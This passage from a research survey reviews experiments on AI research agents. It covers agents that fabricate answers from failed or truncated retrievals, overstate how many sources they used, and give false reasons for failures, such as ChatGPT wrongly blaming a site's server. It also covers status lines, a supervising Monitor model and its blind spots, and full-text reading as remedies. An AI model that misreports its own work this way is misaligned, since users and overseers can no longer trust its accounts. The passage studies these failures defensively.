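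The model also underreported its use of sources. In two answers it gave accurate live Bitcoin prices without citing anything, so it had evidently retrieved data that a count of citations would miss. In another, it said it had answered from memory but cited Britannica. OpenAI scheduled this model for shutdown in July 2026, so these 24 answers are evidence about an older product. They show how a stated count can differ from the citations, but they are too few to show how often agents inflate the count.

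An activity display isn't necessarily a complete log either. Cascade, a coding agent, shows users a summary of its steps. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Cascade's Web Search Behavior, Explicit @web* reports that this display merged several reading passes into one, so a count of the displayed steps would differ from a count of the calls. The agents also did not mention when they had read a page again. In the Codex tests, the agents' summaries understated how much text was missing from truncated pages.

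A claim about how the agent reviewed its sources, such as "I read each paper twice", needs the same check against a log, unless the references alone are enough to disprove it. They were enough in the case of the counselling report, which called its list "cross-verified".

### From single cases to rates

A single well-documented case can prove that a failure occurs. Tow's test of his server rules out the explanation ChatGPT gave him, which is enough to show that a statement like "this page is inaccessible" can't be relied on. Unlike a table of error codes, case reports also show what the failure looks like to a user.

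They can't show how common it is. The expected number of published reports depends on the number of runs $N$, the failure rate $f$, the share $d$ of failures that users notice, and the share $p$ of noticed failures that they write about:

$$\text{expected reports} = N \cdot f \cdot d \cdot p.$$

Suppose a million runs lead to ten reports. The failure rate could be 0.1% if users notice and publish one failure in a hundred, or 10% if they notice and publish one in ten thousand. Counting more forum posts wouldn't determine the rate without estimates of the number of runs and the share of failures that users notice and publish.

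Published cases probably also overrepresent errors that a site owner or author can spot. Tow could easily disprove a claim about his own server, and an editor will recognise an invented summary of his own article. Most people who ask for a research report haven't read its sources, so they may never notice that a plausible description of a paper's methods came from the model's memory.

Recording every operation, including the successful ones, provides the missing denominator. Latent Space's *Why source access failed* does this for research runs from September 2026. The records contain 59,764 operations across 5,586 answers, and 8,821 of the operations failed with an explicit error. In 5,973 of those failures, all from Grok running in the coding tool Cursor, the software running the agent had rejected the call. Leaving out those operations changes the failure rate considerably:

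$$\frac{8{,}821}{59{,}764} = 14.8\%, \qquad \frac{2{,}848}{53{,}791} = 5.3\%.$$

About two thirds of the failures thus had nothing to do with the websites. An agent that blamed the website for every failed call would usually have been wrong, as ChatGPT apparently was about Tow's server. Latent Space warns that the counts include repeated attempts and are not a fair ranking of models. They also leave out failures that produced no explicit error.

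## Experiments on getting agents to read, or to admit they did not

Remedies can target the prompt, the finished answer, the material the agent reads, or the design of its tools and reports. In the experiments so far, requiring the model to print a line stating whether retrieval had worked had the largest effect, and it was one of the easiest changes to make. But that experiment used single lookups in which every result was unusable. Answers based on partial data, such as a summary of an article written from its first two paragraphs, have been much harder to prevent.

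### A status line before the answer

In their experiment with fictional databases, Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to the deployment prompt that required the model to print one line before its answer, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. It had to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value for the question. The instruction listed examples: error messages, nulls and other results with nothing in them, garbled characters, data in an unexpected format, and a "redacted placeholder" where the value should be.

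The account tool returned "#Zx!!" instead of a balance, so the right reply would be the FAILED line, followed by a sentence saying that the service returned an unreadable value.

The researchers compared this with two instructions that told the model to verify the tool's result. One replaced the original instruction to rely on the tool's value, and the other stood beside it. All four prompts faced the same 688 items:

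| Prompt | Dishonest replies | Dishonest rate | Items that improved | Items that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment prompt alone | 97 | 14.10% | | |
| With a verification instruction added | 45 | 6.54% | 67 | 15 |
| With a verification instruction instead of the original one | 31 | 4.51% | 73 | 7 |
| With the status line added | 6 | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |

Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model is allowed to do after a check fails. The verification instructions required it to check the result but offered no alternative to answering, while the status line did. Fischer and colleagues report a similar finding from MedAbstain, a medical test in which giving a model an explicit option to abstain helped far more than a cleverer prompt or a larger model.

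The comparison doesn't rule out other explanations, though. The status line also makes the model commit to a status before it writes the answer, and its list of unusable results closely matches the failures in the test. A model that has just read the words "redacted placeholder" will more easily recognise "[REDACTED]" as one. Offering the FAILED option without the list would show how much the list contributes.

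The 0.87% may also be slightly too low. The researchers tried five instructions on half of the 16 subject areas, chose the best and ran it once on the other half, but the published rate covers both halves. The drop from 97 dishonest replies to 6 is too large for this to matter much.

### Other frameworks and other models

Adding the same instruction to the prompts of three ready-made agent frameworks lowered the dishonest rate in each:

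| Prompt | Without the status line | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 14.10% | 0.87% | 94% |
| CrewAI (eight subject areas only) | 28.29% | 6.09% | 78% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% | 73% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% | 52% |

Sethi and colleagues' defence worked less well in every framework than in their own prompt, so their statement that it "transfers unchanged" is true of its wording but not of its effectiveness. With smolagents, about one reply in 17 was still dishonest.

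The evidence for the status line also comes almost entirely from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers report that a verification instruction lowered fabrication in each of three other models, but the drop was statistically significant in only two.

### The status line as a detector

A program can find the line with a text search, so a developer can act on it without paying for a second model. Across four parts of the data, between 99.69% and 99.89% of the replies marked FAILED were honest reports. Between 45.8% and 49.1% of the replies without the line contained fabrications. A missing line is therefore a strong warning, and software could hold back such a reply or ask the model to try again.

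These figures don't measure how often the line makes a model reject good results. Every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so FAILED was always the right status, and a model that printed FAILED after any result, good or bad, would have scored 100%. A developer would need to know how often good results are rejected before relying on the line.

The status also shows only whether the retrieval succeeded. Sethi and colleagues saw replies in which the model correctly printed FAILED and then gave a false reason for the failure.

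A research agent would need to report a separate status for each claim, or at least for each kind of claim, instead of a single OK or FAILED, because one page can answer some questions and not others. With a single status, an agent that received only the opening paragraphs of the article on nurses' sleep would probably print OK for the whole page. Nobody can infer from single lookups how well separate statuses would work.

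### A plain instruction to be honest

In their longer tasks, Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause telling the agent to say when data was unavailable and never to make up a value it had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, while the rate of correct answers barely changed, at 44.9% compared with 45.6%.

The clause reduced fabrication most when the agent had received an explicit error. The rate fell from 15% to 6% when file permission was refused, from 13% to 7% when a login was required, and from 14% to 10% when there was a network error. It did not fall when the agent received only partial data (38% before, 40% after).

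This makes sense if the agent hasn't noticed that data is missing. An agent that adds up half of the rows in a table got every number from a tool, so it can believe it is following the instruction. The status line may well have the same weakness, since a model must notice a failure before it can print FAILED. The truncated results that Sethi and colleagues used left a visible gap, so their experiment may not have exposed this weakness.

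The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the smaller drop doesn't prove that an honesty instruction is less effective than a status line. Kaynar and colleagues also counted plain mistakes as fabrication, and telling a model to be honest is unlikely to prevent mistakes.

### A second model that supervises the first

The same team also built a supervisor called the Monitor, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents it supervises. Once an error has appeared, the Monitor reviews each further step and counts repeated calls and consecutive errors. It can then add advice to the agent's next turn up to five times per run, for example to stop repeating a call that will never succeed.

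When the agent submits its final answer, the Monitor applies up to four checks, the first three of which are ordinary program code:

1. Grounding: the program extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in everything the tools returned. It objects if none of them appears there.
2. Surface: if the answer contains no value that the program can check, it asks the agent to restate its result and checks again.
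3. Recomputation: if the task asks for a sum, average or count, the program calculates it from the retrieved rows and objects if the answer differs. This happens before the grounding check can reject anything, because a correct total need not appear in any tool output.
4. Drift: for the remaining answers, the model judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

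An objection doesn't end the run. The agent can revise its answer and submit it once more, so a mistaken objection need not cost a correct answer. Over the 2,100 faulty runs, the results were:

| | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Monitor without the drift check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

Unlike the honesty clause, the Monitor also helped agents finish their tasks. The two Llama models gained most, with the smaller one rising from 19% to 39% correct and the larger one from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its accuracy also fell by 5.7 points. The recomputation check may partly explain this drop in accuracy, because it sometimes misidentified the calculation a task required and rejected a correct result.

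It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from checking. A stronger model was advising weaker ones while they worked, which alone could raise their scores, and Kaynar and colleagues did not test the advice without the final checks. The Monitor also uses a lot of extra computation, averaging 6.4 additional model calls per run when the agent itself took about 11 steps.

### Why the Monitor misses truncated text

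The Monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. When the Monitor ran without the drift check, fabrication was 40.7%, no better than with no Monitor.

One reason is that the Monitor is triggered by errors, and a truncated result doesn't produce one. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data (69%). The other reason is that its checks compare the answer with what the agent received. If the agent received only half of the rows and added them up, a program that adds up the same rows gets the same total, so the check passes. Detecting the missing rows would require separate information about the table's size, such as a row count.

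The grounding check would miss some invented details in research reports even if the Monitor always ran it. The check flags a report only when none of its main values appears in the tool outputs. In the invented nursing case, the 40 minutes came from the search snippet, so the invented four weeks of measurement would pass too. The check would also miss the invented wrist sensors, because they aren't a value. A checker for reports would have to compare every claim with the text that the agent received from the cited source.

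### Model judges without anything to check against

An alternative to writing such checks is to ask a model whether an answer looks fabricated. Kaynar and colleagues did this in an early version of the Monitor. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. The model had no way to verify the answers.

Judges also do poorly at recognising false claims of success, which resemble a false claim to have read an article. On this point Sethi and colleagues cite Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), where no configuration of a judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. This measure is the probability that the judge finds a randomly chosen false claim more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. If $s$ is the judge's suspicion score and ties are negligible,

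$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{true}}).$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. At 0.65, the judge would pick the wrong claim as more suspicious in about a third of such pairs.

Judges agree with each other much more when they have the correct answer and a simple task. Two Claude models agreed on 67% of 216 runs when they sorted them by the kind of failure, such as a loop of retries or a drift from the task. They agreed on 94% when they compared the final answers in the same runs with the correct ones and chose among three outcomes. Some of the gain must come from having fewer categories.

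A judge of research reports also needs a complete record of what the agent read, because with an incomplete one the judge can reject a description of a page the agent did read. Fischer and colleagues measured how many claims in their assistant Munin's answers were supported by the passages it had retrieved, but their first logs left out passages from some of its reading tools. With those logs, three separate runs showed no benefit from Munin's tools over a simple search. The benefit appeared only once the logs were complete.

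### Giving agents the full text

Better checking does not give the agent any more to read. Singha Roy and colleagues tested what happens when it has the complete text of its sources. Their measure is a score from 1 to 5 for how far a report's main conclusions overstate the evidence. For each conclusion, one pass through the cited documents collects supporting evidence, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. OpenAI's GPT-5 then decides what change would make the conclusion fit:

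| Score | Smallest change that would make the conclusion fit the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the rest as it is |
| 3 | Change something material, such as how widely the conclusion applies or how certain it is |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion |
| 5 | Replace it with a different one |

The researchers count a score of 3 or more as material overstatement. Two human annotators gave the same score to 58% of 73 conclusions, and GPT-5 matched one of them on 56%. Of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored 3 or more, that annotator also scored 62% at 3 or more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a much harsher judge and matched the annotator on only 19%. The percentages below depend on the choice of judge, but comparisons between reports that the same judge scored should be more reliable.

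GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 first wrote ordinary reports on 61 ResearcherBench questions using web search. The researchers then turned web search off, gave each model the full text of the documents it had cited, and had it write the report again. They also ran both versions with calibration instructions to state the conditions under which a result holds, point out where sources disagree, and not combine separate findings into a stronger conclusion. The model also had to use conclusive language only when the sources clearly warranted it, and to say so if they didn't support a conclusion.

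The shares of materially overstated conclusions were:

| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and calibration instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full texts | 23% | 51% |
| Full texts and calibration instructions | 12% | 25% |

For Luna, the instructions alone removed about 4 percentage points and the texts alone about 6, but both together removed 17. For Sonnet 5, the instructions alone removed 17 points, the texts alone 10, and both together 36. This is probably because an agent can state a study's conditions only if it has received the passage that describes them, and even then it often leaves them out unless the prompt asks for them.

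The models didn't improve their scores by writing less. Reports based on full texts were 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as the originals and contained only slightly fewer main conclusions. One of Luna's original reports, on how AI systems can keep old knowledge while learning new tasks, recommended soft protection of important parameters and ruled out freezing them permanently. That conclusion scored 4 because some of the cited documents showed that freezing works. When Luna had the texts and the instructions, it listed both methods as options, and the conclusion scored 1.

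Some conclusions got worse. In a comparison of two papers on training models to reason, Luna's verdict scored 4 with web search, 1 with the full texts, and 3 when Luna also had the instructions.

The experiment shows what models do with texts they are given. It can't show whether instructions in the prompt would make an agent open more pages or stop claiming to have read pages it hadn't opened, because the score measures overstatement, not false claims of reading.

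### Reading everything or reading selectively

Full texts take many tokens to process. The documents cited in a report came to about 117,000 for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5. In another test, Singha Roy and colleagues had the models revise their original reports using different material, and GPT-5 scored the results against criteria written by experts. Luna's original reports scored 68.3 and Sonnet 5's scored 64.4.

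| Material for the revision | Tokens, Luna | Gain, Luna | Tokens, Sonnet 5 | Gain, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | | +0.4 | | +1.1 |
| Full texts of the cited documents | 117,000 | +4.1 | 324,000 | +9.7 |
| Extracted evidence for and against each conclusion | 11,000 | +4.4 | 65,000 | +12.0 |

The extracts worked at least as well as the full texts and used a tenth to a fifth of the tokens. The revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals, and longer reports can meet more criteria. But revising without new material also made the reports about 50% longer and hardly raised the scores, so length can't explain most of the gain.

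An agent may therefore not need to hold every source in full, as long as something has read the sources in full and looked for evidence against its conclusions. The open agent QUEST, by contrast, receives extracts selected according to the goal it had when it visited the page. The thorough reading still takes compute, because the support and sceptic passes go through every cited document for every conclusion.

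Munin provides further evidence for reading in full. Its reading component puts a document's entire text into a single model call, unless the document is too long. An earlier version summarised the document and answered from the summary. When Fischer and colleagues replaced that version, accuracy rose from 49.7% to 86.4%.

Which papers an agent opens matters more than how many. In Li and Zhao's experiment, a rule that forced an agent to inspect more papers did not change how many questions it answered correctly, because the agent mostly opened the wrong ones.

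### Tools that report their own failures

Agents handle explicit errors better than defective data, so developers could make tools report defective data as an error. Sethi and colleagues suggest this as future work but have not tested it. The software around a fetch tool might check for a subscription notice, an empty page body or text that breaks off, and add a warning before the model receives the result.

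Kaynar and colleagues came close to testing this. When they replaced misleading partial data with a statement that the data was unavailable, agents fabricated less than half as often, and the share of correct answers rose from 42.0% to 60.5%. The agents presumably did better because they looked for another source, and every task in the experiment had one. A research agent denied the two opening paragraphs of a paywalled article might have nothing to replace them with, so it would make more sense to keep the text and label it as incomplete.

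Munin already distinguishes several reasons why its reading component may come back without an answer:

| Outcome | What happened | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| `not_found` | Munin read the document, and the answer isn't in it | The agent can treat this as a real negative result |
| `extraction_failed` | Munin found the document but couldn't read it, for example because it is a scan | The operator adds it to the collection again |
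| `ambiguous` | Several documents match the reference | Someone has to choose, and Munin may not simply take the first |
| `out_of_scope` | The document is in a part of the collection that the user excluded | The user can widen the search |
| Resolution miss | Munin neither has the document nor can download it | The operator records a gap in the collection |

Of the five results, only `not_found` is evidence about what the document contains. If the tool returned "no answer" in all five cases, the agent could easily write that a paper doesn't report side effects when the tool had failed to read it.

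This scheme can fail on a paywalled article. Only the opening paragraphs are readable, so a question about the study's methods would probably lead to `not_found`, and the agent would wrongly conclude that the article doesn't describe them. Munin's "thin_evidence" label doesn't help, because it marks searches with fewer than three strong scholarly results. The problem matters less for Munin, which works mainly with PDFs that a research group has collected, than it would for an agent on the open web.

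### Quote a sentence or abstain

Munin's reading component must also quote the exact sentence that supports its answer or return `not_found`, a rule Fischer and colleagues call the quote-or-abstain contract. In the nursing case, an agent following this rule would have to quote a sentence about wrist sensors before mentioning them, and the two opening paragraphs contain none.

The rule doesn't prevent misreading. In about 9% of its positive answers, the component quoted a real sentence but misinterpreted it. It can also quote the wrong paper. If the model makes up a DOI (the identifier that publishers give a paper), that DOI may belong to a different paper, which the component then reads and quotes accurately. Munin therefore also accepts titles, and it logs any identifier that came from neither the user nor an earlier tool result.

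Fischer and colleagues tested how the whole Munin system behaves when a source is missing. They asked 50 questions, removed the 49 papers that contained the answers, and asked again without internet access. Munin now declined to answer most of the questions it had answered correctly the first time: 28 of 32 with Qwen3.6, 24 of 27 with Qwen3.8 and 16 of 20 with gpt-oss-20b. It gave wrong answers to three, one and none of these questions, respectively. They also asked about 100 papers that don't exist. Munin refused 98 times with Qwen3.6 and 100 times with Qwen3.8, and it never cited a real paper from the collection in place of an invented one with any of the three models.

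These results are good, but they are for all of Munin's parts together, so they don't show how much the outcome codes or the quotation rule contributed.

Part of the caution may come from the models. When the researchers gave them only five abstracts and no tools, Qwen3.6 declined 75% of 199 questions and Qwen3.8 declined 50%. The questions asked for specific facts that an abstract often lacks, so the missing information was easier to notice than it would be in a request for a summary. With the full system, both models declined less than 8% and answered about 87% correctly.

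### Rules about citing unopened pages

A developer could also forbid an agent to cite pages it hasn't opened. Munin uses a weaker check. After each answer, its software flags any web address or paper that appears in no tool result, and any "et al." citation whose surname appears in none. This catches references from memory, but it misses pages the agent saw only as search snippets, because those appear in a tool result.

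A stricter rule would accept a citation only if the tool log shows that the agent successfully fetched the page. None of the experiments described here tested such a rule. It would be easy to enforce, but it would reject claims that a long search excerpt fully supports, and an agent could satisfy it by opening a paywalled page and receiving only the first two paragraphs. It seems more sensible to limit what the agent may say about a page it knows only from a search excerpt than to limit which pages it may link to.

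Software would probably enforce any such rule more reliably than a prompt. Fischer and colleagues twice changed Munin's instructions to stop it from making too many tool calls. Both attempts failed, and they then set a limit of 30 calls per answer in the code.

### Stating how much of each source the agent read

For longer reports, Munin retrieves about 100 candidate papers and selects 25 to 30 to read in full. It can keep others based on their abstracts. Each citation records whether Munin had the full text, the abstract or only a snippet. Fischer and colleagues argue that "synthesised from 100 sources" overstates the work if the system knew 70 of them only from abstracts.

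If the software takes these labels from the tool log, the model can't exaggerate them. They can still be wrong when the tool doesn't detect that a text is incomplete. The software might label the nursing page "full text" because the fetch succeeded and returned readable prose. Munin's three labels also don't include one for partial text, which is what an agent gets from most paywalled articles.

Munin includes this feature, but Fischer and colleagues do not report testing the labels' effect. An experiment could compare reports with and without the labels and count the descriptions that go beyond what the agent received. It could also test whether readers notice when a detailed account of a study's methods is labeled "abstract".
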